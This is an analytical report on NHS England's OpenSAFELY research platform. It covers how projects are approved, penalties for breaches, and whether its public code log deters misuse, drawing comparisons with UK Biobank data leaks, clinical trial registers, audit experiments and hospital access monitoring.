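Project approval also lets reviewers see who has a commercial interest in a study. On 23 June the GP representatives supported a study, co-sponsored by GSK, of whether the company's shingles vaccine reduces dementia. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026), the minutes of that meeting, records praise for the applicants' account of the public benefit. The group had not agreed criteria for commercial projects when it supported the study. It discussed them later in the meeting but did not settle them.

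None of these interventions was a final refusal or was binding on NHS England. The data advisers announced afterwards, in April, that they would stop saying whether they supported an application and would assess its risks instead.

NHS England can also be the applicant. In March it asked to use OpenSAFELY to monitor the prescribing of obesity drugs, so it had to decide whether to approve its own project. The data advisers supported the work, welcomed the chance to review it, and suggested that NHS England seek independent review of similar projects in future. Without outside advice, NHS England's approval would be a weak check on its own projects.

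### How long approval took

NHS England accepted applications from 23 February to 30 April 2026 and promised every applicant a decision by 31 May. The August minutes do not include the dates when Nottingham and Camden applied, but Nottingham almost certainly applied in that period. Its reference number is AOS-2026-1001, and by 8 June NHS England was already seeking advice on applications 1003 and 1032, which arrived after Nottingham's if OpenSAFELY numbers applications in order of arrival.

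Camden's case is less certain. Its number, 1053, is higher than any in the June minutes. The application most likely dates from late April, but it could be later.

If both teams applied in the window, they waited at least 103 days for the GP representatives' support, which came 72 days after the promised date for a final decision. They then still needed NHS England's approval. The minutes don't include a decision date for either project, so the total time from application to approval is unknown.

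The GP representatives account for little of the delay. NHS England asked for their advice on 3 August and received it eight days later. For the applications in the March and June minutes, getting this advice took between 8 and 15 days. Most of the delay came before NHS England asked. The minutes don't include a reason, and the applicants may have caused some of the delay, for instance if they had to supply more information.

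Other teams waited past the deadline too. On 23 and 30 June the GP representatives were still giving their first advice on applications from what looks like the same round, and they held two of them for more information. In the service's first months, NHS England had one month to take a batch of applications through two advisory groups and decide on them, so the missed deadline may reflect a poor start more than the time approval normally takes. Even so, a team that planned to start in June might have lost a season's work.

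### Which checks became lighter

In 2022, Goldacre and Morley recommended quicker access for safe users because trusted research environments protect patients better. If the records never leave the environment and the software limits what a researcher can see, trusting the wrong researcher should do less damage. In exchange for the quicker access, every such environment would publish a log of its activity to earn public trust.

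OpenSAFELY has delivered the secure environment and the log, but a comparison with earlier practice shows that the faster access rules are only partly in place.

| Rule | What has changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of research | From COVID-19 only to most health research | Looser |
| Type 1 opt-out | Ignored for projects 1 to 155, respected for later ones | Tighter |
| NHS England's decision on each project | Still required | Unchanged |
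| Charge | £25,000 a year from April 2026 | Tighter |

Some of the paperwork is also lighter than for ordinary requests for NHS data. The form for the migrants' health study had "not applicable" where applicants usually state their legal basis for processing personal data, apparently because this study's applicants would receive only anonymous results. The data advisers asked NHS England to look at this again, since someone must have a lawful basis for running the analysis even if the applicant doesn't need one to receive the results. Teams also don't have to justify on the OpenSAFELY form why the National Data Opt-Out isn't applied, although NHS England says it makes the same assessment as for other requests.

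Remote execution explains these concessions better than the public log does. A researcher who never receives personal data has less to justify, whether or not anyone publishes a record of the runs. The Oxford team doesn't treat its log as a reason to drop the rules. The Bennett Institute's governance staff write in *The legal basis* that without rules on access, and a system for checking that people follow them, OpenSAFELY "simply couldn't function".

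The proposal for faster access has therefore been tested only weakly. Researchers can write and test their code before approval, which may save time later. But NHS England still has to decide on every project, and in 2026 it was slow to do so.

### Penalties for breaking the rules

The Data Access Agreement legally limits each user's work in OpenSAFELY to their approved project. Users also may not try to identify anyone in the data, share their login, or probe the system's security. They may look at unreleased results only from within the UK.

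OpenSAFELY immediately suspends a researcher suspected of a breach while it investigates. If it confirms the breach, it can remove the researcher permanently, suspend the rest of the team or the whole organisation, and notify the ethics board that approved the study. It can also inform a professional regulator such as the General Medical Council, which can end a doctor's career. The researcher's employer faces unlimited liability under its contract with NHS England. In serious cases the researcher may also have committed a crime under the Data Protection Act 2018, which prohibits re-identifying people in data without authorisation, or under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

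These penalties depend on checks made before any code is logged. OpenSAFELY knows who its users are, has their signatures, and has a contract with their employers. An anonymous user who ran code in public would have much less to lose. But most of the penalties apply to people and organisations rather than projects, so a service could keep them while relaxing project approval, provided each user had to state a purpose and stick to it.

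Users must report incidents immediately, including near misses. Under OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy*, the person who reports an incident and their project team must stop work on the platform until OpenSAFELY's incident team lets them resume. This limits the damage from a real breach, but it also gives a researcher who has made a small mistake, such as leaving a screen visible to a colleague, a reason not to report it.

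The policy also forbids users to discuss an incident with anyone except the staff handling it, although they should tell their line manager. OpenSAFELY says this is to reduce further risk, which makes sense while a leak is still open, since publicity could lead others to the exposed data. But the policy sets no end date for the restriction.

OpenSAFELY reports incidents to NHS England, whose data protection officer decides whether to tell the patients affected. NHS England must notify the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours if an incident is likely to put people's rights at risk. The policy does not require anyone to tell the public, so a researcher's breach might never become public, even though the log shows their failed jobs under their name.

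## What the operating record shows

OpenSAFELY has run researchers' code on real patient records since 2020. If people can catch misuse by reading its public log, there might be some examples after six years, such as an outsider spotting an odd entry or NHS England stopping a project after a complaint. There is no such case in recent minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight group. How much that means depends on how heavily people have used the service and whether anyone has read the log.

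### Projects, job requests and papers

The Bennett Institute's December 2024 booklet, *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY*, has the fullest counts. Later counts appear in a July 2025 Pulse Today news report, *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, and in the patient leaflet *NHS OpenSAFELY*. OpenSAFELY's jobs website gives every request a number.

| Measure | Count | Date | Source |
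|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 181 | December 2024 | Bennett Institute |
| Projects | 195 | July 2025 | Pulse Today |
| Approved COVID-19 projects | 200 | December 2025 | *NHS OpenSAFELY* |
| Organisations with analysts on the platform | 32 | December 2024 | Bennett Institute |
| Organisations with published research | Over 25 | April 2026 | OpenSAFELY |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 86 | December 2024 | Bennett Institute |
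| Research papers | Over 90 | December 2025 | *NHS OpenSAFELY* |
| Latest job request number | 26,017 | 27 April 2026 | OpenSAFELY |
| Files that output checkers reviewed | 12,700, in 1,100 requests | December 2024 | Bennett Institute |

The numbering had reached 26,291 by 12 June, so users were making about six requests a day that spring, or slightly fewer if the database skipped some numbers.

A volunteer who wanted to check all the logged code would have a lot to read. Between July 2021 and April 2023, 50 projects by outside teams joined the first phase of the co-pilot scheme. According to the booklet, they made over 10,000 requests (more than 200 per project), containing more than 50,000 jobs.

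Output checkers have less to read than someone reviewing the full log, and they are required to read all of it. Most checks took under 30 minutes. Co-pilots follow the work of the teams they support, but no outsider is required to read the log.

The platform was also fairly quiet in 2025, because interest in COVID-19 research had faded. The oversight group's June minutes (OpenSAFELY, 2025) record one published paper and two preprints since January. Output then rose slightly, to four papers and two preprints between October and the following January.

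### Optum, the contract and the first non-COVID projects

The booklet advertises access to 58 million patient records, but researchers have not been able to use all of them. In July 2024, OpenSAFELY (2024) told users that the half of the service in the data centre of Optum (then called EMIS) would stay closed while NHS England negotiated terms with the record suppliers. It was also closed in January 2026. By then Optum had signed an initial contract, which OpenSAFELY described in that month's minutes as the first stage of restarting the service there.

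According to the same minutes, over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the expanded service. The law obliges practices to comply, so the figure isn't evidence of their confidence in the service. It also overstates how much data researchers could reach, because it includes practices on Optum's system, where the service wasn't yet running. Doctors' representatives told Pulse Today that nobody can query a practice's data until the practice has signalled approval, so patients' records at practices that haven't responded remain unavailable.

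Oxford's contract with NHS England was due to expire in November 2026. In January the two sides were hurrying to renew it to avoid interrupting the service, and it is unclear whether they finished in time. The Bennett Institute published advice for new users on 5 November, so it evidently expected more to join.

The contract pays for 50 projects a year. That was enough for COVID-19 research, but the team expected more applications than it could support and planned to rank them, according to OpenSAFELY's minutes for October 2025. Somebody has to choose between applicants when places are short, however much the public can see afterwards, and this reason for approval is unrelated to misuse.

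A few non-COVID projects were testing the new service by January 2026, the month before general applications opened. Almost everything known about how people behave on OpenSAFELY therefore comes from COVID-19 research.

In April 2026, NHS England proposed approving OpenSAFELY requests that met set criteria without sending each one to the data advisers or to the official responsible for information risk. NHS England would still have to decide on every project. The advisers were broadly supportive, according to NHS England's minutes of their meeting on 23 April, and NHS England suggested testing the criteria on six applications, three at a time. The recorded discussion of the proposal doesn't mention the public log.

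### Who reads the log

NHS England has presented public code as a way to catch wrongdoing. At an April 2026 meeting with its public advisory panel, someone described the code repository as an important safeguard because it lets people identify and scrutinise inappropriate activity. NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) include no example of anyone doing so.

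The oversight group's minutes for June 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 mention no independent audit of the log, no error that an outsider found in published code, and no complaint that began with a log entry. The minutes are short summaries of two-hour meetings, so these omissions are only weak evidence that no such cases occurred, but a group set up to oversee the software would presumably want to hear of them.

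The group's members include the British Medical Association and medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, so few outsiders are better placed to read the log. Yet in January 2026 the group asked the Bennett Institute's chief technology officer for an overview of activity on GitHub and across the service. This suggests that members don't routinely follow the log and need someone to summarise it.

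The Pilot Directions call for "an appropriate framework of audit and assurance". They also require NHS England to publish details of each query, including the code, its purpose and the lead analysts' names, so openness is a legal duty as well as a feature of the software. NHS England evaluated the service in December 2025, and the oversight group heard that the report was positive and that the data advisers had endorsed it. But NHS England is responsible for the service, so its evaluation is a weaker check than an outside audit.

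There is better evidence that outsiders follow the approvals. medConfidential republishes the data advisers' minutes on its own website. The GP representatives found the possible breach of the machine-learning rules by reading Bristol's application. The one public controversy discussed in the June 2025 minutes was also about permission. It concerned Foresight, an AI project in a different trusted research environment, and members worried that people would mistake it for an OpenSAFELY project.

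Other researchers are probably the log's most attentive readers, because someone who wants to re-use a script has a reason to read it closely and may find a mistake. The booklet says that shared tools make it easier for users to check and re-use each other's code, but that doesn't show how often they do.

### Reported incidents

The three sets of minutes also record no breach by a researcher and no stopped project. OpenSAFELY's rules would allow a breach to stay private, so this is weak evidence too.

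OpenSAFELY had a problem in 2024 with the rule on type 1 opt-outs, although researchers did not cause it. According to the minutes for October 2023 (OpenSAFELY, 2023), the leaders of 81 of the 97 older projects exempt from the rule expected to finish by the end of June 2024.

The difficulty was that TPP's records would not show an opt-out if a patient registered it after leaving a practice that used TPP's system. To get the service running again in August 2024, OpenSAFELY (2024) excluded everyone who had left a TPP practice while alive. It warned that this would cause "a range of serious epidemiological issues", partly because the remaining data was less representative of the population.

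A reader of the log could hardly have found this problem, because the code could correctly exclude everyone whose opt-out was in TPP's records and still miss people whose opt-outs TPP had never received.

### Why a clean record cannot isolate the log

Even if no researcher has ever misused OpenSAFELY, the record can't show whether the log is the reason. The log might have prevented misuse, but so might NHS England's approval, the training, the contracts or the output checkers. No outside projects have run with only a log, so there is no comparison group.

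The software also removes many opportunities for misuse. In ordinary prescription records, a patient who received a statin three times has three rows, each with a date. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) explains that a study dataset can have only one row per patient. The researcher must decide in advance what to keep, such as the first date, the last date and the number of prescriptions. In October 2025 the team was also changing the system so that each project could reach only the data it had requested. This would prevent researchers from straying into other data, leaving fewer violations to find through the log.

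The number of projects is also small. Even a perfect record over 200 projects would be compatible with misuse in 1.5% of projects, because at that rate a run of 200 clean projects would still happen about one time in twenty. That 1.5% would be the rate with approval in place. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every misuse. In practice people don't, so the record is even weaker evidence.

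OpenSAFELY could test the log directly, with fairly little effort, by submitting a harmless request that plainly departs from its project's stated purpose and seeing whether anyone outside OpenSAFELY reports it. If the project's repository is private, outside readers might have to wait a year for the code that shows the departure.

### UK Biobank, where approved researchers held the data

UK Biobank approved projects for years without remote execution. The charity holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on about 500,000 volunteers, which universities and companies apply to use. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries use the data. Until late 2024 they could download it to their own systems, according to Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026), an Arabic-language news report.

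Some researchers with access to UK Biobank data accidentally published it online. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that participants' data had appeared online dozens of times, without names. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one dataset with millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates, for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's help, a reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find that person's diagnoses.

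The researchers had been trying to share their code, as some journals require, and had posted data along with it. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices to have files taken down. Arab48 reports that hundreds of repositories were removed but some of the data remained online.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that after 14 years of sharing their data "we have no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". The word "unwillingly" presumably excludes the volunteer who helped the reporter. UK Biobank may not know whether others were identified, because a snooper who matched a record to a participant would have no reason to report it.

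In April the data was offered for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba. Britain's technology minister said three research institutions in China had legitimately downloaded it, according to WTOP News' *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), an Associated Press story. He said nobody had bought it, and the institutions lost their access.

Approval didn't prevent the sale listing or the accidental uploads, and a log of runs on UK Biobank's own platform wouldn't have either, because the platform doesn't record what researchers do with copies they have downloaded. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the Alibaba case to argue that review before access is too limited and that oversight should continue afterwards, complementing approval rather than replacing it. The case supports the first part of that argument well, but it can't show whether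 approval was worth keeping, since nobody knows what the applicants UK Biobank turned away would have done.

### UK Biobank's new rules on public code

UK Biobank still encourages researchers to publish their code, but it now checks what they post much more closely. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to search their old repositories for participant data and declare all their public code accounts. Since then they have had to run an audit tool on new files before posting them to GitHub. Training became compulsory in March. Penalties include permanent bans and legal action against institutions.

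UK Biobank also searches GitHub and similar sites every day. A quick scan checks the full history of each file for patterns such as participant ID numbers. An AI system then reads any suspicious repository to identify what the project does and assess whether it exposes real data. People check the results before UK Biobank asks for anything to be removed.

This is one way to get a large body of public code read without relying on volunteers. But ID numbers are easier to search for than analyses that stray from a project's purpose, and it would take separate testing to know whether an AI system could find such analyses reliably.

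Git keeps deleted files, so UK Biobank's *Repository Management Best Practices for Sensitive Data* suggests copying the clean files into a new public repository without their history. This protects participants, but it would make a public log less useful because it removes the saved versions that a log entry would point to. Readers would then have to trust the researcher that the published code was the code that ran.

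### When code is safe to publish

In the Guardian's investigation, outsiders found a problem in public research code, but publishing the code had caused that problem. Publishing analysis code is safe only when the researchers who wrote it never held the data. OpenSAFELY can require publication with much less risk because its researchers have no patient records to upload.

Code can leak data even from a secure platform if researchers can see the data while they write. UK Biobank warns in its policy that scripts for its online platform may have run on participants' data and can carry some of it into a public repository. OpenSAFELY avoids most of this risk by having researchers write their code using dummy data.

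Code can expose credentials as well as data. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that the security company ControlPlane found leaked credentials in the British government's public code. A password in a script could let a stranger into a system even if the script contains no data from that system. OpenSAFELY's researchers shouldn't need to put a database password in their code, because the job runner fetches the code and runs it for them.

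## Studies of public registers and audits in other fields

OpenSAFELY has no comparison group, so evidence on how public records affect conduct has to come from other fields. A plausible hypothesis is that a record deters misconduct when someone is responsible for reading it and can penalise what they find. Clinical trials, village road-building and hospital records can test this, because in some cases anyone could read the record but nobody had to, and in others an official was certain to check it.

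### Clinical trials with missing results

A company or university that runs a clinical trial may prefer not to report the results if the treatment fails. A US law, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, can fine the sponsor of an overdue trial more than $10,000 a day.

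Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford, which also builds OpenSAFELY, measured how often sponsors obeyed the US law requiring them to report trial results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used a copy of the whole register downloaded in September 2019. Of its 316,342 trials, 4,209 were covered by the law and had results due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%). Including late results raised the figure to 63.8%, which left 1,523 trials with no results. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

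The group also runs a website that lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and adds up the fines the FDA could have imposed. The researchers described the site as live in 2018, so it was probably running for most of the time they tracked compliance, from March 2018 to September 2019. The share of trials reporting on time levelled off in July 2018. We can't know what sponsors would have done without the website, but naming them on it didn't produce a visible, sharp rise in compliance.

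DeVito and colleagues estimate that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no public record of any enforcement action by the agency under the rules that took effect in 2017. An FDA official had told them that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance. The researchers conclude that poor compliance probably reflects this lack of enforcement.

That is plausible, but their study couldn't test it, because no group of sponsors faced fines. Good organisation matters too. The sponsors with the most trials on the register had almost 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who deal with such cases, blame missed deadlines and staff turnover more often than deliberate concealment.

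Newer figures show modest improvement at best. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, compared with 36.2% in the Oxford group's 2019 data. The two analyses selected trials differently, which may account for some of the change. In Europe, which has a similar deadline, the Oxford group found 49.5% compliance in 2018. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), a short news item, gives a figure of 48% for results posted by the legal deadline and mentions new enforcement measures by the European regulator.

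### What happened when the FDA wrote to companies

The FDA can send a sponsor a preliminary notice, then a formal notice, and then fine the sponsor. According to Wicks and Clissold, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. By comparison, on one day in March 2026 it sent sponsors and researchers reminders about more than 3,000 trials.

The formal notices seem to work, though the evidence here is only two cases, both described in TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first notice in 2021, had results for an abandoned cancer drug in a paywalled journal, but added them to the register only after the FDA threatened it with fines. Ocugen received a similar warning about an eye drug in 2022 and posted its results within the 30 days allowed. Both companies responded to the threat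 alone, since the FDA had not collected a fine from anyone as of April 2026. The FDA still uses the notices sparingly. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the most recent letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

Reporting was also much better for trials that the FDA had examined when deciding whether to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers the trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials from before the law applied and for all 41 from afterwards. They posted results for 32 of those 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval.

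This is a more encouraging result for the same law, but the sample contains only approved drugs. Their makers had favorable findings to report and a regulator already reading their evidence. The sample excludes the trials most likely to go unreported, such as those of abandoned drugs.

### Comparing published papers with registered plans

A computer can spot an overdue trial by comparing two dates. Checking whether researchers did what they said they would do takes more work. Trial registers make this check possible because they record which outcomes a team planned to measure. The check matters because a team that measures twenty outcomes and reports only the flattering ones can make a useless treatment look effective.

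In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or register entry from before the trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 papers had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported only 55% of planned secondary outcomes, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

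The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 papers, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* also issued a formal correction to one trial report. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure whether either the journals or the trial teams reported later trials more accurately.

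The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration and protocol. The comparison took COMPare's researchers one to seven hours per trial. A second researcher then checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. Few readers would do this much work for a paper they only wanted to use.

Editors at *Annals* objected that register entries are often vague or out of date, and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. The first objection has some merit. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, and a reader can't tell whether a trial followed its plan if there are three versions of it. The second objection doesn't apply to COMPare, which accepted any change that the authors disclosed.

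The team knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had identified, so inaccurate reading doesn't explain why so little happened. The readers couldn't correct the papers themselves, and the editors who could had approved them for publication. An outsider who found drift in OpenSAFELY's log would be in a similar position, because they would have to report it to OpenSAFELY or NHS England, which had let the project go ahead.

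### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

Neither the trial register nor COMPare had a comparison group, so they can't isolate the effect of scrutiny. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment that can. The experiment involved 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to build a road with government money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before building began, 283 villages learned that auditors would definitely check theirs.

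Olken separately tested public scrutiny. The village teams that built the roads had to explain their spending at open meetings, but villagers rarely attended without a written invitation, which the village head controlled. In about two-thirds of the villages, chosen at random, the experimenters distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In half of these villages, they also distributed anonymous comment forms and read a summary of the replies aloud at the meeting.

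To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The researchers surveyed local prices and wages, calculated what each road should have cost, and compared this with the village's accounts. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so most of this effect must have come from officials expecting an audit rather than auditors recovering money. Auditors had visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps because auditors were less likely to object to that.

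The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms significantly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Olken argues that workers have a strong personal reason to check whether they were paid, whereas everyone benefits from honest spending on gravel and can leave the checking to someone else. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which prevented village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

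Misuse of pooled medical records is more like missing gravel than missing wages, because a patient can't tell from OpenSAFELY's log whether a particular run included their own record and has little to gain personally from reading the code.

Auditors also read their findings aloud at a village meeting, where officials had to respond. Most findings concerned procedure rather than provable theft, and prosecutions were rare, but officials risked embarrassment and the loss of future projects. The experiment therefore suggests that publicity works better when an expert has already done the checking.

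In *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis of the experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that inviting public participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without a promised audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people do less checking when they know officials will do it.

This result comes from dividing up an existing experiment's data after the fact, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the lack of interest in OpenSAFELY's log might partly reflect people's trust in NHS England's approval, and more people might read the log if nobody approved projects first. But even in the Javanese villages without a promised audit, meetings had real power, because the project team couldn't receive its next payment until a meeting had accepted its accounts.

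### Hospital staff who opened records without permission

The evidence closest to OpenSAFELY's subject comes from a large academic medical centre that uses software to monitor which staff open which patients' records. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 staff whom the software had flagged between January and July 2018. Each had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating.

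The hospital identified 444 staff members as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose. On the night of the incident, it emailed 219 of them to tell them this and that it violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. By the end of July, four of the emailed staff (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%), who did so 326 times in total. The hospital disciplined nobody until the study was over.

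All 444 people had opened the records despite the monitoring. The study can't show how many of their colleagues the monitoring deterred. A short message from someone who had evidently read the log then almost eliminated repeat offences.

The email may have worked partly by informing staff rather than frightening them. In 313 of the 326 repeat incidents, staff returned to the same patient's record. The hospital forbids staff to look up relatives and friends without written authorisation, and some may have been following a relative's care without knowing the rule. A researcher who has completed OpenSAFELY's training and signed its agreement has less excuse for misunderstanding the rules, so a reminder might have less effect.

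The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also states that the hospital randomly selected the staff who received the email. Its description of the statistics refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently come from a different study. Culbertson worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. However, the counts are consistent with each other, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

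The speed of the warning probably mattered, because over a quarter of the repeat incidents happened within ten days of the first. On OpenSAFELY, an outside reader may have to wait a year to see a project's code, and by then all of these incidents would have been over.

Weaker evidence suggests that staff also care about punishment. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital, found that both the certainty and the severity of sanctions predicted whether staff intended to follow the privacy rules. But the survey measured stated intentions, which are a poor substitute for records of what staff did.

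### A campaign group reads the NHS register

The NHS publishes a register of the patient data it releases to other organisations. The privacy campaign group medConfidential reorganised these entries by recipient and added warnings in its *NHS Digital Data Release Register*. On its page for Public Health England, formerly the national public health agency, the group counts 3,262 files that the NHS released "unsafely". It appears to mean that the agency received its own copies of the data instead of using it in a trusted research environment, so the figure is not a count of known breaches.

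A more specific warning is that the agency received files from the same dataset in the same month both with and without the patients who had opted out. The identifiers matched, so anyone holding both versions could compare them. If one file listed 1,000 people and the other 970, the 30 people missing from the second would be those who had objected, and their records would still be in the first.

medConfidential acknowledges that the agency may never have made this comparison. The agency also had exemptions from the opt-out for some of its work, so it may have been entitled to both versions. Even so, an outsider spotted a real weakness using nothing but a public register.

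One of the agency's agreements covers 65 datasets, and medConfidential links it to 11 sets of minutes from the NHS's data advisers. The entry's space for benefits the data has already produced contains only a link to a letter setting out the agency's role.

The warning about opt-outs contains no mention of an investigation, a reply from the NHS or a change in practice, and medConfidential has no power to demand any of these. The register covers only data releases, whereas OpenSAFELY's log covers each analysis, so a reader as persistent as medConfidential could learn more from the log, at least once the code is public.

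### Whether the reader needs the power to punish

The studies support the hypothesis fairly well, but penalties seem to matter less than it implies. Olken's auditors rarely sent anyone to court, the FDA had never collected a fine, and the hospital punished nobody during its study. People still changed their behaviour when they expected an official to check, or learned that one had. In each case the official could have taken further action, so these studies don't show that a reader with no authority would have the same effect.

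The outsiders without authority found many problems, but there is little sign that conduct changed as a result. Nobody ran a controlled test of the Oxford group's website, COMPare's letters or medConfidential's warnings, so they might have had effects that nobody measured. Olken did test wider public scrutiny, and its effect depended on who had a personal reason to check and perhaps on whether an auditor was coming.

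OpenSAFELY already has penalties, so on this evidence its log would probably be a stronger deterrent if someone had the job of reading it and promptly contacting researchers about anything odd. At about six job requests a day, spending an hour on each would occupy one person nearly full time, although many requests are reruns that would need less.

### How closely these settings resemble OpenSAFELY

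None of these settings is a close match for analysis by named, accredited researchers who can't see the data.

| Setting | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US trial results | Professionals with reputations to protect, under a public deadline | The offence is a missing result, which software can detect |
| COMPare | Experts compare a stated plan with the finished work | The researchers already hold their data, and journals decide on corrections |
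| Javanese roads | Officials know in advance that someone may check | The motive is money, and engineers can measure what is missing |
| Hospital records | Identifiable staff with authorised logins use patient records | Staff can read named patients' records, and the log is not public |
| NHS data releases | A public record of who uses NHS data and why | It lists organisations and files, not what a person did with them |

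COMPare is the best guide to how hard it would be to detect drift, and the hospital study to how individuals might respond when someone notices their snooping. Casual snooping should be much rarer in OpenSAFELY than in a hospital, where staff can look up a record with a few clicks, because an OpenSAFELY researcher would have to write a program to single someone out and get the result past the output checkers.

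People in all five settings also needed some form of permission beforehand. Ethics committees review clinical trials before they start, a forum of villages chose which roads to fund, the hospital gave its staff their logins, and the NHS signed agreements before releasing data. These studies compare stronger and weaker checks on people who already had permission, so they can't show what would happen if a public record replaced permission.

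## What patients, doctors and privacy campaigners accept

OpenSAFELY's public log could be worth keeping even if it deterred nobody, because national schemes for GP records fail when patients and doctors won't accept them. The government abandoned care.data after the public and health professionals turned against it in 2014. A similar scheme launched in 2021 and collapsed within weeks. OpenSAFELY has been more widely accepted, even by privacy campaigners, but their support may owe more to its other safeguards than to the log.

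### The citizens' juries of 2021

Some of the most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from three citizens' juries that met online between March and May 2021. A citizens' jury gives ordinary people information about a policy, lets them question experts, and asks for their recommendations. The organisers recruited 54 people who broadly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and views on data sharing. One jury had members from across England, one from Greater Manchester and one from Sussex. Each jury sat for 36 hours over eight days, and each member received £480.

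The jurors considered three programmes that relied on the emergency COPI notice:

- The Summary Care Record, which health professionals use when treating a patient. The NHS added extra details from GP records for over 50 million people without asking for their explicit consent.
- The NHS COVID-19 Data Store, a new central collection of patient data. The companies involved included Palantir, an American data firm.
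- OpenSAFELY.

The witnesses included academics, NHS representatives and medConfidential. All three juries saw the same presentations, which an oversight panel checked for bias. OpenSAFELY's team also took part, according to the Bennett Institute (2021).

Laverty, Jones and colleagues observed the juries' small-group discussions for *The power and promise of transparency* (2024). The paper reports high support for the three programmes, on condition that the public got more transparency and a clearer account of how the programmes would be governed in future. No juror thought the programmes should continue indefinitely without independent scrutiny. The paper describes the votes only in general terms, so it doesn't show whether jurors preferred OpenSAFELY to the Data Store. But jurors broadly supported two programmes that weren't built around a public log of analyses, so such a log can't have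 been essential to their support.

Jurors supported the programmes mainly because of the benefit to society. One thought the sharing was worthwhile if it helped or saved a single person. Jurors were much less happy with how the government had introduced the programmes. Most hadn't known that they could opt out of some data sharing, and they asked why ministers hadn't mentioned the changes at the daily televised briefings.

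Some also found it hard to object. A juror in Sussex felt that complaining about the rushed process made you look like you didn't care that people were dying. Others worried that people would take them for conspiracy theorists. So the votes may overstate how comfortable people were.

### What jurors wanted from transparency

Jurors mentioned transparency more than 350 times in their small groups. Laverty and colleagues take this to mean that jurors wanted to know who collects and shares the data, and to be reassured that someone oversees those people. OpenSAFELY's log helps with the first, because it names the researchers and their organisations, but it can't provide oversight. One juror asked for "clear transparent audit paths", which sounds like a request for a log, but the juror may have wanted an official to check the records rather than to check them personally.

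Jurors also wanted to know where the data was. They were uneasy about cloud servers and foreign companies, and often talked about bringing data back "in-house" under NHS control. OpenSAFELY partly meets this wish by leaving GP records where they are. But private companies own the data centres that hold them, which a public log wouldn't change, and jurors tended to trust companies less than the NHS.

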